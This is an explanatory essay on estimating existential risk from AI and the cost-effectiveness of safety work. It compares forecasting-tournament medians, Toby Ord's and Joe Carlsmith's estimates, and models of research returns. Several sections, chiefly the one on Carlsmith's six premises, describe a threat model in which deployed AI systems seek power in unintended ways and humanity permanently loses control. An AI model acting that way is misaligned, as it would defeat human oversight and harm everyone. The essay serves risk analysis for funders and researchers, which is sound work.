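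The surprises are still evidence about when powerful AI will arrive, which a modeller can use. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants for the risk of extinction by 2100 if AGI, defined as AI that can cheaply replace human labour, arrives by 2070. The median rose from 0.225% to 1% among the superforecasters who answered, and from 2% to 6% among the AI experts. A modeller who now thinks AGI by 2070 is close to certain has good reason to use these conditional medians, which are roughly three to four times as high. Using them reduces the ratio between the two groups from about nine to six. When the organisers instead asked participants to assume a year of explosive economic growth by 2070, with world output at least 15% above its previous peak, the medians were 1% for superforecasters and 3% for experts.

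These figures date from 2022. The institute has since recruited a panel of 339 experts in computer science, the AI industry, economics and AI policy, and surveys them about once a month on AI progress. Unlike a single tournament, repeated surveys of the same people can show how quickly their expectations change.

### Choosing between the two medians

The student's calculator offers both tournament medians as options. Its default risk level, the 0.75% wrongly credited to Samotsvety, lies between them. The student wanted a low estimate, partly to persuade friends who doubted that AI was dangerous, and so leaned towards the more sceptical forecasters. With the default, *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* values a new researcher's work at $5.1 million a year in donations to GiveWell's charities. Using the superforecasters' 0.38% instead reduces this to about $2.5 million, while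 the experts' 3% would raise it to about $20 million.

The calculator uses a low risk for AI but a high one for other dangers. For the latter, it cites the tournament's experts for a risk of roughly 3% per century, then assumes 2% per generation, which is even more pessimistic. A high risk from other causes leaves fewer future people for AI safety work to save, so both choices lower the estimate. That is reasonable for a minimum estimate, but few forecasters would hold both views. In the tournament, people who gave low probabilities for AI extinction also tended to give low probabilities for the other dangers.

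The cost of removing one basis point of risk differs by the same factor of eight. The table below uses Greaves and MacAskill's assumption that $1 billion removes 1% of the risk. It also includes the two groups from the 2023 project, whose figures cover existential catastrophe, not only extinction.

| Whose median | Risk by 2100 | Cost per basis point |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned group, 2023 | 20% | $50 million |
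| AI experts, 2022 | 3% | $333 million |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.38% | $2.6 billion |
| Sceptical group, 2023 | 0.12% | $8.3 billion |

With the experts' median, the work falls between the $100 million Zhang was comfortable paying and the $1 billion Zhang leaned against, so the decision could go either way. It is well above $1 billion with the superforecasters' median. Jones's rough lower bound for safety spending falls in the same proportion, from 5.4% of consumption with the experts' figure to 0.7% with the superforecasters'.

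The argument for trusting the superforecasters is that they have a record of putting sensible probabilities on uncertain events and have less of a stake in the answer. The experts were a convenience sample, and about 42% had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. In both groups, the people who were best at predicting others' answers also gave lower estimates of risk. Among the top fifth, the median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088% for superforecasters and 0.24% for AI experts, though that included only five experts. Superforecasters did better at this task only because they were better at predicting each other, and Hadshar notes that they are a small social group who often discuss forecasts together.

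Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolved within about two years, mostly about politics and economics. Knowing the technology may matter more when it is changing quickly, and the AI results up to 2025 fit that view. Who chose to take part could also have affected either group's forecasts. Karger suspects that some of the most worried experts were too busy trying to reduce the risks to spend months forecasting them. Three superforecasters declined to take part because they thought the risks weren't real.

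A modeller who is unsure which group to trust can take a weighted average of their estimates. Equal weights give a risk of 1.69%, more than four times the superforecasters' 0.38% and over half the experts' 3%. Giving the experts only 10% of the weight yields 0.64%, nearly 70% above the superforecasters' median. Using 0.38% in an expected-value calculation therefore requires near certainty that the experts are wrong. A modeller who trusts the two groups equally would overstate the risk by less than a factor of two by using 3%.

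Karger advises running a model with both medians. If the conclusion holds under both, the choice doesn't matter, but if it changes between 0.3% and 3%, the modeller should be uncertain about it. Karger's example is the economist Matt Clancy's work on whether scientific progress is worth its dangers, in which Clancy showed how much the results depended on which group's forecasts he used.

Even if a modeller runs both medians, the true value may lie outside them. Researchers know little about how well people judge very small probabilities, and members of the public gave far lower answers when the institute changed the format of the question. One modeller has rejected the tournament's figures for nuclear war outright. *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated?* uses the history of war deaths and a model of famine to estimate the annual chance that nuclear war causes extinction at about six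 in a trillion. If that rate held until 2100, the total risk would be more than a million times lower than the superforecasters' 0.074%. The estimate has its own weaknesses, such as an assumed one-in-a-million chance of extinction if the world can't grow enough food. Nobody can repeat the exercise for AI, because there is no comparable history of AI disasters.

### No forecast of what safety work achieves

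None of this evidence measures responsiveness. According to Hadshar, the tournament had no conditional questions about AI extinction, so participants never forecast the risk under two different amounts of safety work. The questions added afterwards varied only the arrival of powerful AI. Hadshar lists tractability among the things that matter for decisions but that the forecasts don't cover. Three months before the tournament began, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) had already proposed scoring people's judgements about the effect of measures to reduce risk, as well as their forecasts of the risk itself.

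The organisers asked participants how they would divide three resources among the dangers: an extra $10,000, the time of 100 new researchers, and $50 billion in a world where nobody was yet spending anything. Both groups gave AI the largest share of each, except that the superforecasters, in their final answers, gave nuclear war the largest share of the $50 billion. Hadshar suggests that participants saw AI as underfunded at the margin, which would be a judgement about responsiveness. But they may have favoured AI because they thought it the greater danger, since the superforecasters thought extinction from AI about five times as likely as extinction from nuclear war. Either way, a share of a budget can't be converted into a reduction in risk.

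The 2023 project came a little closer to measuring responsiveness. The concerned group's strongest cruxes tended to be about alignment and alignment research, so their answers show how much less worried they would be if the research went well. Measuring responsiveness would also require an estimate of how much an extra $1 billion improves the chance that the research goes well.

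## Individual experts' estimates of the risk

A modeller can use, instead of a group's median, the risk estimate of one person who has thought about AI for years. Some of these estimates are overall guesses, where the person weighs everything they know and states one probability. Others are decomposed, where the person splits the path to catastrophe into steps, gives each step a probability and multiplies the probabilities.

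### Toby Ord's one in ten

Ord made a much-cited overall guess in *The Precipice*, a 2020 book on threats to humanity's future. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six from all sources and one in ten from "unaligned artificial intelligence" alone. *Critical review of The Precipice*, an essay, points out that AI therefore accounts for about ten of the roughly seventeen percentage points of risk.

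Ord explained his one-in-ten estimate in an interview, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020). The estimate covers futures in which people survive but have no say, as well as those in which AI kills everyone. A later cost-per-life calculation reuses it, but any such calculation also needs an assumption about how many people would die.

Ord's 10% combines a 50% chance of AI surpassing humanity this century with a 20% chance of then losing control. The 50% reflects his own knowledge of AI and matches what surveys of AI researchers and of the public had found. For the 20%, he pointed to the people trying to align AI with human values, who were finding it extremely difficult and weren't very hopeful. The split is a quick way of explaining his guess, and he doesn't claim that anyone must accept it on his evidence.

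Ord also warned readers not to treat the number as precise. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* reports that, according to his book, each estimate shows the right order of magnitude and "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower", and adds that even this sounds too confident. In the interview, Ord said that somebody who put the AI risk at 2% wouldn't really be far from his view, and that the same actions would make sense either way. That is reasonable for deciding whether to take AI seriously, but less helpful to a funder comparing grants. If $1 billion removes 1% of the risk, as Greaves and MacAskill assume, Ord's 10% gives a cost of $100 million per basis point, the price that Zhang was comfortable paying. A factor of three either way gives a range from $33 million to $300 million, and a 2% risk gives $500 million.

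It is also unclear which dangers the 10% covers. *Some thoughts* lists several besides an AI that seizes control, including AI that makes catastrophic mistakes while trying to obey, AI that serves a malicious owner, and AI that destabilises nuclear strategy. Ord's chapter concentrates on AI seizing control but mentions other threats. Like the answers to AI Impacts' general extinction question, the 10% may therefore include deliberate misuse.

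### The safety work that Ord's figure already assumes

Ord's one-in-six estimate of the total risk takes into account the efforts he expects people to make as the dangers become harder to ignore. If humanity kept mostly ignoring them, he would put the total at about one in three. If those efforts also halve the risk from AI, his 10% estimate for AI would rise to 20% without them.

Ord's 10% is the risk that remains after AI safety work is taken into account. If a modeller valuing the whole field believes that this work halves the risk, then the risk without it would be 20%, and the benefit is ten percentage points. Halving Ord's 10% would give only five percentage points, half the correct figure.

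For a single extra grant, the error probably runs the other way. Ord's 10% is a suitable starting point if the grant adds to the work he already expects. But that work will include much of the easiest research, so the grant will probably remove a smaller share of the risk than the same money would in a neglected field. A modeller who combines Ord's 10% with a relative reduction estimated for a neglected field is using two figures that assume different amounts of safety work, and will probably overestimate the grant's benefit.

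The figure is also old, since Ord wrote the book when the leading systems were game-playing agents. In *The Precipice Revisited* (Ord, 2024), he said that the threat he had focused on doesn't directly apply to language models, which aren't inherently agents and have read a vast amount about human values. He added that companies were racing harder, which makes matters worse, and that people would probably be able to turn language models into powerful agents. In September 2026, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described "breathtaking leaps in autonomy" over the previous year. Some of these changes raise the risk and others lower it, so there is no simple way to update the one-in-ten estimate.

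### Joe Carlsmith's six premises

Joe Carlsmith, who worked at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), broke his estimate of the risk into parts in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). The report covers one kind of disaster, in which AI systems seek power in ways nobody intended and humanity permanently loses control. These systems outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and understand what they would gain from having power over people.

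Carlsmith's argument has six premises, all about the period up to 2070. Each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true.

1. Such systems become possible and affordable to build: 65%.
2. There are strong incentives to build them: 80%.
3. It is much harder to build systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but still look attractive to deploy: 40%.
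4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage: 65%.
5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power: 40%.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe: 95%.

The product is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

or about 5%. Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two for similar disasters that don't fit all six premises. In May 2022 he added a note raising the overall estimate to above 10%, without new figures for the premises.

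A decomposed estimate is easier to update than Ord's. A modeller who is now almost certain that such systems will be affordable by 2070 can replace the 65% with 100%, which raises the product to about 8%. This is also the figure to compare with Ord's 20% chance of losing control once AI surpasses humanity. Ord's figure is about two and a half times as high, though the two men define the technology differently.

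Although Carlsmith's 40% for the third premise looks like an alignment-difficulty number, subtracting it from one doesn't give the probability of success. Even if alignment is much harder, people might notice the problem in time or recover from the first failures. Carlsmith's report also doesn't estimate responsiveness, because he didn't ask which projects could lower the risk.

### How other people rated the same premises

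Twelve reviewers, including philosophers, forecasters and AI safety researchers, gave their own probabilities. Their overall estimates ranged from 0.00002%, from the philosopher David Thorstad, to above 77%, from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Four were below 1% and four above 10%. The median was 2.75% and the mean about 17%.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' forecasts, later asked some of them to forecast the premises. The superforecasters first worked alone, then questioned each other on a shared platform, and could revise their answers in May 2023, according to *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (Carlsmith, 2023). Their final figures are medians. In the table, the reviewers' medians leave out anyone who skipped a premise or merged it with others.

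| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Reviewers | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Systems feasible | 65% | 70% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Alignment much harder | 40% | 57.5% | 58% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 65% | 25% |
| 5. Humanity loses power | 40% | 50% | 5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 85% | 40% |
| Product of the six figures | 5% | 9% | 0.2% |
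| Overall estimate | 5% | 2.75% | 1% |

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three premises, including the difficulty of alignment. They reached a lower total because they thought people would usually prevent or contain the damage. Their 5% for humanity losing power accounts for the largest part of the difference. A modeller who knew only their 1% risk estimate might wrongly conclude that they expected alignment to be easy.

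The forecasters' 40% for the last premise is partly a value judgement, since it depends on how bad an AI takeover would be. Carlsmith saw little reason to defer to forecasters on that. Using his 95% instead would raise the product of their estimates from 0.2% to 0.5%.

The estimate also depends on the cutoff date. In a second part of the project, superforecasters gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070 and, if it arrived by then, a 6% chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200. Together, these imply a 2.4% risk by 2200, more than double the 1% for 2070.

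### Does multiplying premises bias the answer?

One objection to this method is that a long chain of premises makes the overall risk estimate too low. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, calls this the multiple-stage fallacy, and Carlsmith discusses three ways it could happen.

When people estimate a later premise, they may not fully imagine that the earlier ones have come true. In a world where AI has already done $1 trillion of damage by seeking power, for example, governments have probably ignored several warnings, which should make the next failure more likely. People also hesitate to give very high probabilities. Someone who never goes above 90% will give a six-premise argument at most 53%, and a twelve-premise argument at most 28%, however strong the evidence. Finally, the premises may leave out some routes to catastrophe. Somebody might build a dangerous system out of scientific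 curiosity, for example, without any strong incentive. Carlsmith accepts that missing routes make his figure a lower bound, even for disasters caused by power-seeking AI.

The reviews contain some support for the objection. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's six answers multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%. The superforecasters' overall estimate of 1% is about five times the product of their medians, though this gap is weaker evidence than it looks because the product of a group's medians can differ from the median of its members' products. Among the reviewers, the product is 9%, which is higher than their median estimate of 2.75%. One anonymous reviewer gave at least 50% to five premises but only 10% to the fourth, and so ended up at 2%. A single low answer like this greatly reduces one person's total but barely changes the group's median for that premise.

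Carlsmith replied that using fewer premises can also mislead, by hiding how many things have to go wrong. In the discussion under *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he said giving up on breaking claims into parts wasn't a solution. He also tried a version with three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again came to about 5%. As he admitted, this is a weak check, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six.

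Soares wanted to reverse the argument and list everything that must go right for humanity to survive. With six such conditions, each 80% likely, the chance of survival would be only 26%. Carlsmith's appendix restates his premises in terms of avoiding catastrophe, but there humanity is safe if any one premise fails, so it doesn't test Soares's proposal. The direction of any bias depends on which outcome the modeller breaks into steps, so a decomposed estimate isn't necessarily too low.

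Another criticism is that multiplying probabilities makes intuitive guesses look precise. One reviewer wanted a simpler argument with less detail and precision. Small changes to the inputs also compound. Raising each of Carlsmith's first five probabilities by a fifth would have given a product of about 13%, and lowering each by a fifth would have given 1.7%. His low and high inputs gave totals from about 1% to 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood.

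Carlsmith defends his use of numbers by arguing that phrases like "significant risk" are worse, since two people can use the same phrase while disagreeing enormously. Ord made a similar case for publishing his table. The superforecasters' answers show that numbers do make disagreements easier to find. But a cost-effectiveness model that uses 5% should also be run at 1% and 40%. On Greaves and MacAskill's assumption, those risks give costs of $1 billion and $25 million per basis point.

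### Personal estimates in 2025 and 2026

Public interest in such numbers jumped in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused leading AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, backed the warning in a post. He said that AI could kill all humans and put the chance at ">10% within the next decade" (quoted in Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?*).

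Axios set this beside figures from other prominent people. The table adds the estimates by Ord and Carlsmith.

| Person | Date of estimate | Probability | Outcome | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toby Ord | 2020 | 10% | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI | About 2120 |
| Joe Carlsmith | May 2022 | Above 10% | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | 2070 |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | – |
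| Evan Hubinger | September 2026 | Above 10% | Human extinction | Within a decade |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI pioneer | – | 10 to 20% | Human extinction | – |
| Elon Musk, head of xAI | – | Up to 20% | AI catastrophe | – |

Several of these people give estimates of roughly 10%, but they are forecasting different things. Hubinger's 10% covers a period one-tenth as long as Ord's, and a narrower outcome. If the danger continued at Hubinger's rate for a century, the chance of extinction would be at least 65%. Averaging Hubinger's figure with Ord's would produce a number with no clear meaning.

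"Above 10%" also has no upper limit, so putting exactly 10% into a formula gives the lowest benefit consistent with Hubinger's statement rather than an estimate based on Hubinger's best guess. Axios notes that, inside an AI company, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. If people mean it that way, it works better as a reason for concern than as a number to multiply by.

Some current warnings contain no number. According to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026), Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who has joined its board and safety committee, had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually and be made safe, but now saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. His change of mind is notable, but a modeller can't tell whether "meaningful" means 2% or 30%.

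### Deferring to a few named people

Named experts' estimates probably appeal to modellers largely because they are convenient. Ord gives figures for many dangers under one definition, so a modeller can compare AI with pandemics or nuclear war without mixing sources. *Some thoughts* said in 2020 that its author knew of no other single source nearly as comprehensive. The author also moved a good way towards Ord's numbers after learning what they were, because Ord was clearly intelligent and had thought about the subject for much longer. Carlsmith's estimate appeals because readers can see each step and change the ones they reject.

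There are good reasons to give these experts more weight than a typical survey respondent. They have spent far longer on the question, define the outcome, and explain their reasoning. Employees of AI companies also see models before the public does. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) argues that this makes it reckless not to take them seriously, and reports that dozens of insiders had sounded increasingly worried over several months.

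Inside knowledge should improve forecasts of when powerful systems will arrive and how well current alignment methods work. It helps much less in predicting whether governments and companies would contain a failure, the step on which the superforecasters disagreed most with Carlsmith.

Critics quoted by Axios say that Anthropic and OpenAI exaggerate the power of their products to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that favours established companies. Hubinger's post came weeks before a share offering that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. But Hubinger was supporting a former colleague who had just called the industry reckless. Hubinger also said that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control, which would be unlikely to reassure investors. Marketing also can't explain Ord's and Carlsmith's estimates, since neither was selling an AI model.

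Selection is a more serious problem. Carlsmith wrote that he discussed AI risk mostly with friends and colleagues, a group formed largely around concern about the subject, and that he had chosen his job because of the same concern. He expected this to distort his thinking in ways he could only partly correct. He also thanked Hubinger, Christiano, Soares and Yudkowsky for comments on earlier stages of the project, so any agreement among the five isn't fully independent.

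Modellers also have to choose whose estimate to use, and that choice can largely determine the result. All twelve reviewers considered the same argument, yet the highest estimate, from Soares, was nearly four million times the lowest, from Thorstad. Modellers can't tell from the reviewers' expertise which estimate is right, because nobody has a record of correctly forecasting existential catastrophes.

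Carlsmith's response to the superforecasters is a reasonable example of partial deference. He didn't adopt their 1%, because their written arguments hadn't moved him much, their record was less proven on distant questions, and he already knew that many thoughtful people worried less than he did. But he reasoned that if higher numbers from them would have made him more worried, lower numbers had to make him somewhat less worried. A weighted average, like the one for the two tournament medians, has a similar effect. Weighting the superforecasters' 1% equally with 10%, the bottom of Carlsmith's revised range, gives a risk of 5.5%, or about $180 million per basis point on Greaves and MacAskill's assumption. Reducing the weight on Carlsmith's figure to a tenth gives 1.9%, or about $530 million per basis point.

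## Estimates of how much safety work helps

Surveys, tournaments and individual experts seldom estimate how much additional safety work would help, so modellers usually have to estimate this themselves. Some assign probabilities across a range of possible difficulties. Some state how likely success is at one or two levels of effort and draw a curve through those points. Others guess what the whole field achieves and divide by its cost or headcount.

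### Spreading probability over the possible difficulty

In 2014 the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt proposed a way to value research on problems of unknown difficulty. He suggested that when nobody knows even roughly how much work a problem needs, each order of magnitude should be treated as equally likely, which is called a log-uniform distribution. For example, the problem would be as likely to need $1 billion to $10 billion of work as $10 billion to $100 billion.

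Suppose the solution costs at least L and at most H. The probability that a total of x is enough is

P(x) = ln(x/L) ÷ ln(H/L)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The probability is 0 when x equals L and 1 when x equals H. Doubling the total from x to 2x raises it by

[ln(2x/L) − ln(x/L)] ÷ ln(H/L) = ln 2 ÷ ln(H/L)

The x cancels out, so every doubling within the range is equally likely to be the one that solves the problem.

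If L is $100 million and H is $1 trillion, H is 10,000 times L, and the chance per doubling is 0.693 ÷ 9.21, or about 7.5%. Dividing 100% by the number of doublings between $100 million and $1 trillion, which is slightly more than 13, gives the same answer.

The calculation uses no facts about AI except any used to choose the two bounds. A funder deciding today also knows that the money spent so far hasn't solved the problem. That rules out the easier possibilities and raises the chance that the next doubling of spending solves it to ln 2 ÷ ln(H/x). The table shows the chance with and without this update for several pairs of bounds.

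| Least it could cost (L) | Most it could cost (H) | Chance per doubling, judged in advance | Chance for the next doubling, after $1 billion without success |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $1 trillion | 7.5% | 10% |
| $1 million | $1 trillion | 5% | 10% |
| $100 million | $100 trillion | 5% | 6% |
| $100 million | $10 billion | 15% | 30% |
| $10 billion | $1 trillion | 15% | 0% |

The first two rows end at the same figure because the lower bound no longer matters once spending has passed it. In the last row, spending hasn't yet reached the lower bound, so another $1 billion achieves nothing by itself, though it brings the field closer to the point where money starts to help.

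If all of the risk comes from unsolved alignment, the last column is also the relative reduction in the basic formula. With the first pair of bounds, the second billion dollars removes 10% of the risk, ten times what Greaves and MacAskill assumed for $1 billion. At Ord's 10% risk level, that is $10 million per basis point of risk reduction.

The amount already spent matters as much as the bounds. After $10 billion without success, another $1 billion raises total spending by only a tenth and removes about 2% of the risk. Greaves and MacAskill's 1% would fit a field that had already spent around $27 billion.

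Small estimates are very hard to get from this method. For a doubling of spending to have only a 0.1% chance of success, the upper bound would have to be about 10³⁰¹ times the lower one. Any plausible bounds give several percent per doubling, as long as current spending lies between them. Someone who thinks safety research is nearly useless therefore has to reject the setup, for example by arguing that money can't solve the problem before powerful AI arrives.

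A modeller can include that possibility directly. Assigning even odds that no amount of money would work in time lowers the 10% in the first row to 4.3%. Without such an allowance, the method gives absurd results near the upper bound, because it implies that after $500 billion of failed research, the next doubling of spending is certain to succeed.

The method also treats alignment as a single problem that is either solved or not, though partial progress might prevent some disasters and not others. It measures effort in dollars, although doubling a field's budget in a year may not double its useful work. The method is a reasonable default for somebody who has no idea how hard the problem is. Anyone with better information should use that information, and should at least publish the bounds, since the whole judgement lies in choosing them.

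### Fitting a curve to stated beliefs

A log-uniform spread makes every doubling equally valuable. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, instead assumed that extra work helps most when the field is partly prepared, and less when it is hopelessly behind or nearly safe. They wanted to know how quickly funders should spend, given that AGI might arrive in any year.

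In their model a single funder controls all the money for reducing AI risk and divides its spending between research and influence. Research covers technical knowledge, skilled people and safe models. Influence covers the funder's control over how AI gets built, for example through personal connections or new laws. Together these determine preparedness, and preparedness determines the chance of success if AGI arrives that year. The formula is a logistic curve, which is S-shaped:

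success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−l(S − S₀)))

Here S is preparedness, S₀ is the level at which success has even odds, and l sets how steep the curve is. (One formula in the essay leaves out the reciprocal, which would make every probability greater than 1.)

Two stated beliefs are enough to fix the curve. Suppose somebody sets today's preparedness at 1, gives a 25% chance of success if AGI arrived now, and would give 50% if preparedness doubled to 2. The second belief makes S₀ equal to 2, because that is where the odds are even. For the first belief, rearranging the formula gives

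ln(0.25 ÷ 0.75) = l × (1 − 2)

so l is ln 3, or about 1.1.

In later work with the model, Cook defined the difficulty settings partly by the chance of success if AGI arrived that year. This was 25% for easy, 10% for medium and 4% for hard. Each setting also had its own slope. The table below combines those three probabilities with invented second beliefs to show how much the second belief matters.

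| Success at today's preparedness | Success if preparedness doubled | l | S₀ | Gain from 10% more preparedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 50% | 1.10 | 2.0 | 2.1 points |
| 25% | 30% | 0.25 | 5.4 | 0.5 points |
| 10% | 50% | 2.20 | 2.0 | 2.2 points |
| 4% | 50% | 3.18 | 2.0 | 1.4 points |
| 4% | 8% | 0.74 | 5.3 | 0.3 points |

The curve interpolates between two beliefs, the chance of success today and what doubling the effort would achieve, and extends them to other levels of effort. A survey could supply the first. The second is already a judgement about how much extra work helps, and the curve can't replace it. Two people who agree that success has a 25% chance today can still differ fourfold about the value of a little more preparation, and someone who puts today's chance at 10% can expect slightly more from extra work than someone who puts it at 25%.

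Cook said he spent "at least five minutes" on each parameter. Cook and Corlouer stress that their results depend on guessed inputs, and they built a notebook where readers can enter their own. They also acknowledge that the model poorly handles research by people outside the funder's control, which matters most if AGI is far off, and that it keeps features such as diminishing returns fixed over time.

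### What the curve implies about money

The essay uses the model to estimate how much extra money raises the probability of success. Cook and Corlouer varied the funder's starting money around a baseline of $4 billion and recorded the probability of success under the best spending plan, discounted for other catastrophes that might come first. The last column below divides the extra money by the extra probability.

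| Starting money | Discounted probability of success | Cost per added basis point, from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| $40 million | 4.4% | – |
| $400 million | 9.2% | $0.8 million |
| $2 billion | 21.9% | $1.3 million |
| $4 billion | 31.7% | $2.0 million |
| $4.4 billion | 33.2% | $2.7 million |
| $6 billion | 38.6% | $3.0 million |
| $40 billion | 66.8% | $12.1 million |

At the baseline, another $400 million raises the chance of success at a cost of about $2.7 million per basis point. That is far below both the $100 million that Zhang was comfortable paying and the $10 billion implied by Greaves and MacAskill's deliberately cautious inputs. Part of the difference comes from two assumptions in the model that don't hold for an ordinary grant: starting money can earn a return for years before the funder spends it, and the funder always spends at the best possible time.

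Doubling the starting money from $2 billion to $4 billion adds 9.8 points, fairly close to the 7.5 points per doubling in the first log-uniform example. This agreement is no evidence that either figure is right, because in both cases the modeller chose the inputs, which roughly determined the size of the result.

The model is better suited to comparing spending plans, which is what it was designed for, because an error in the overall chance of success affects both plans. But the best plan still depends on the difficulty setting. If AGI is likely around 2030, the best plan spends about 35% of the money each year in the hard case and 25% in the easy case. If AGI is likely around 2050, the order reverses, with about 5% a year in the hard case and 15% in the easy one. Cook and Corlouer attribute similar behaviour at different budgets to the curve's S-shape, because a funder with a large budget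 can reach the steep middle of the curve right away, while one with a small budget does better to save until it can get there.

Responsiveness also depends on factors unrelated to how hard alignment is, such as whether funders have advance warning of AGI. In one version of the model, the funder learns that AGI is a year away and spends 20% of its money in that year. This raises the discounted probability of success by 56% compared with having no warning.

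The budget is also out of date. The essay appeared in October 2022 and lists the FTX Foundation as one of the main funders, but FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange behind the foundation, collapsed a few weeks later.

### Guessing the whole field's effect and dividing

NunoSempere prefers to start from the achievements of everyone working on AI safety, because their combined effect is larger and easier to picture than one researcher's. Estimating one researcher's effect directly would mean multiplying the chance that their research agenda makes sense by the chance that it prevents a catastrophe nobody else would have prevented. The product would be too small for anyone to have an intuition about it.

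His estimate has four inputs, each a range:

| Input | Low | High | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk removed by the AI safety community | 0.01% | 2% | 200 |
| People in the community | 300 | 10,000 | 33 |
| Cost per person per year | $70,000 | $150,000 | 2.1 |
| Average career so far, in years | 3 | 7 | 2.3 |

NunoSempere estimates total spending by multiplying the number of people by the yearly cost per person and the number of years. Dividing that total by the risk removed gives $1.8 million to $1.25 billion per basis point.

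The most favourable ends of all four ranges would give about $0.3 million per basis point, and the least favourable would give $10.5 billion. The published range is narrower because four uncertain inputs rarely all fall at the same extreme. It still includes both prices Zhang would gladly pay and prices Zhang was inclined not to pay. Most of the width comes from the first input, the guess about what the field has achieved, so better payroll data would hardly narrow it.

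SoGive, which commissioned the work, added its own doubts. It suspected that the community might have removed more risk than this, that the community might be smaller, and that careers so far might be much shorter, all of which would make safety work look cheaper. It also thought each person might cost more, which would make safety work look more expensive.

The estimate counts only the good that the community has done. NunoSempere acknowledges that the community's overall effect could be negative, because warning people that AI will be powerful may encourage some of them to build it. He points out that people from the rationality community, a movement closely tied to AI safety, were involved in creating DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

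Subtracting such harm can greatly raise the estimated cost of reducing risk. Suppose the field had removed one percentage point of risk through research and added 0.9 points by speeding up AI development. The net reduction would be 0.1 points, and the cost per basis point would be ten times higher. NunoSempere suggests that a funder could restrict itself to work with little potential for harm, such as interpretability (the study of what happens inside AI models). A funder could also argue that AI already gets so much attention that safety work can't add much more. That argument is fairly strong for a new grant in 2026, but it doesn't apply to an estimate that divides the field's past effect by its past cost, because that estimate has to include any past harm.

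### Why the next researcher adds less than the average one

Dividing a total by a headcount gives an average, but a person choosing a career or a funder choosing a grant needs the marginal effect, which is the difference one more researcher or dollar makes.

An estimate written for people considering careers in AI safety had this problem. It put the alignment research community's chance of averting disaster at 10% in scenarios where safety work could plausibly matter and AI would be misaligned by default. It then divided that chance by the expected number of people in the field. With 1,000 people, each would be credited with 0.01 percentage points, or 100 microprobabilities.

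A commenter objected that the chance of averting disaster with 500 people must be much more than half the chance with 1,000. If so, the thousandth person adds less than the average person. The commenter proposed spreading the probability of success over successive doublings of the field's total effort, and suggested that results would be similar but a bit smaller if each doubling reduced risk by 5% to 10% in relative terms. The student's calculator uses the lower end of that range. The proposal closely resembles Cotton-Barratt's method, but the commenter chose the value of a doubling directly, while Cotton-Barratt derived it from two bounds.

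The person who made the career estimate accepted the point and added a correction. In the corrected estimate, each new researcher contributes slightly less than the one before, at a rate that depends on how much worse the field would do at half its size. The result is very sensitive to that assumption. Suppose 1,000 people have a 10% chance of averting disaster. If 500 people would have a 7% chance, the 1,001st researcher adds about 38% of the average contribution, but if 500 would have a 9% chance, that falls to only about 5%.

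The microdooms post addresses the same problem by having total benefit grow with the logarithm of the workforce. In the same invented field of 1,000 people, with no benefit until the second person joins, the next researcher adds about 14% of the average contribution, or 14 microprobabilities instead of 100. Half the field would keep 90% of the benefit. The two rules therefore agree on the effect of halving the field but differ by more than a factor of two on the value of one extra person. Even a well-informed estimate of the effect of halving would leave that gap, because it doesn't determine how steep the curve is near the field's current size.

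Another commenter doubted that anyone could write down the right curve and thought returns might increase in places. A brilliant researcher might have no chance of making AI safe alone but some chance with an organisation built around them, and the last few people to join could contribute more than the average member. This is a good reason not to apply a logarithmic rule to a small project. It is less persuasive for a field of thousands of people, where new money mostly funds more of the kinds of work already under way.

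Some people also contribute much more than others. The career estimate used the average researcher because somebody who hasn't yet entered the field can't know how much they will contribute. If a few people do most of the useful work, the typical entrant will achieve much less than that average. But a programme that selects its participants well may do better than the average. NunoSempere makes this argument for MATS, which trains promising researchers under experienced mentors. He thinks the programme probably reduces risk at least as cheaply as the community has on average.

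Good selection raises the estimate, while diminishing returns lower it. If the next ordinary researcher is worth 14% of the average, MATS participants would have to be about seven times as productive as ordinary entrants for the average to be the right figure. Using the average implicitly assumes that they are, which may be true but needs to be argued for.

### The Cross-Cause Fund

Rethink Priorities now uses estimates like these to allocate donations. Its Cross-Cause Fund, which launched in May 2026 and succeeds the organisation's 2023 tool, pools donations and divides them among funds working on global health, animal welfare and catastrophic risks. The AI safety share goes to the Frontier AI Fund, run by the grantmaker Longview Philanthropy.

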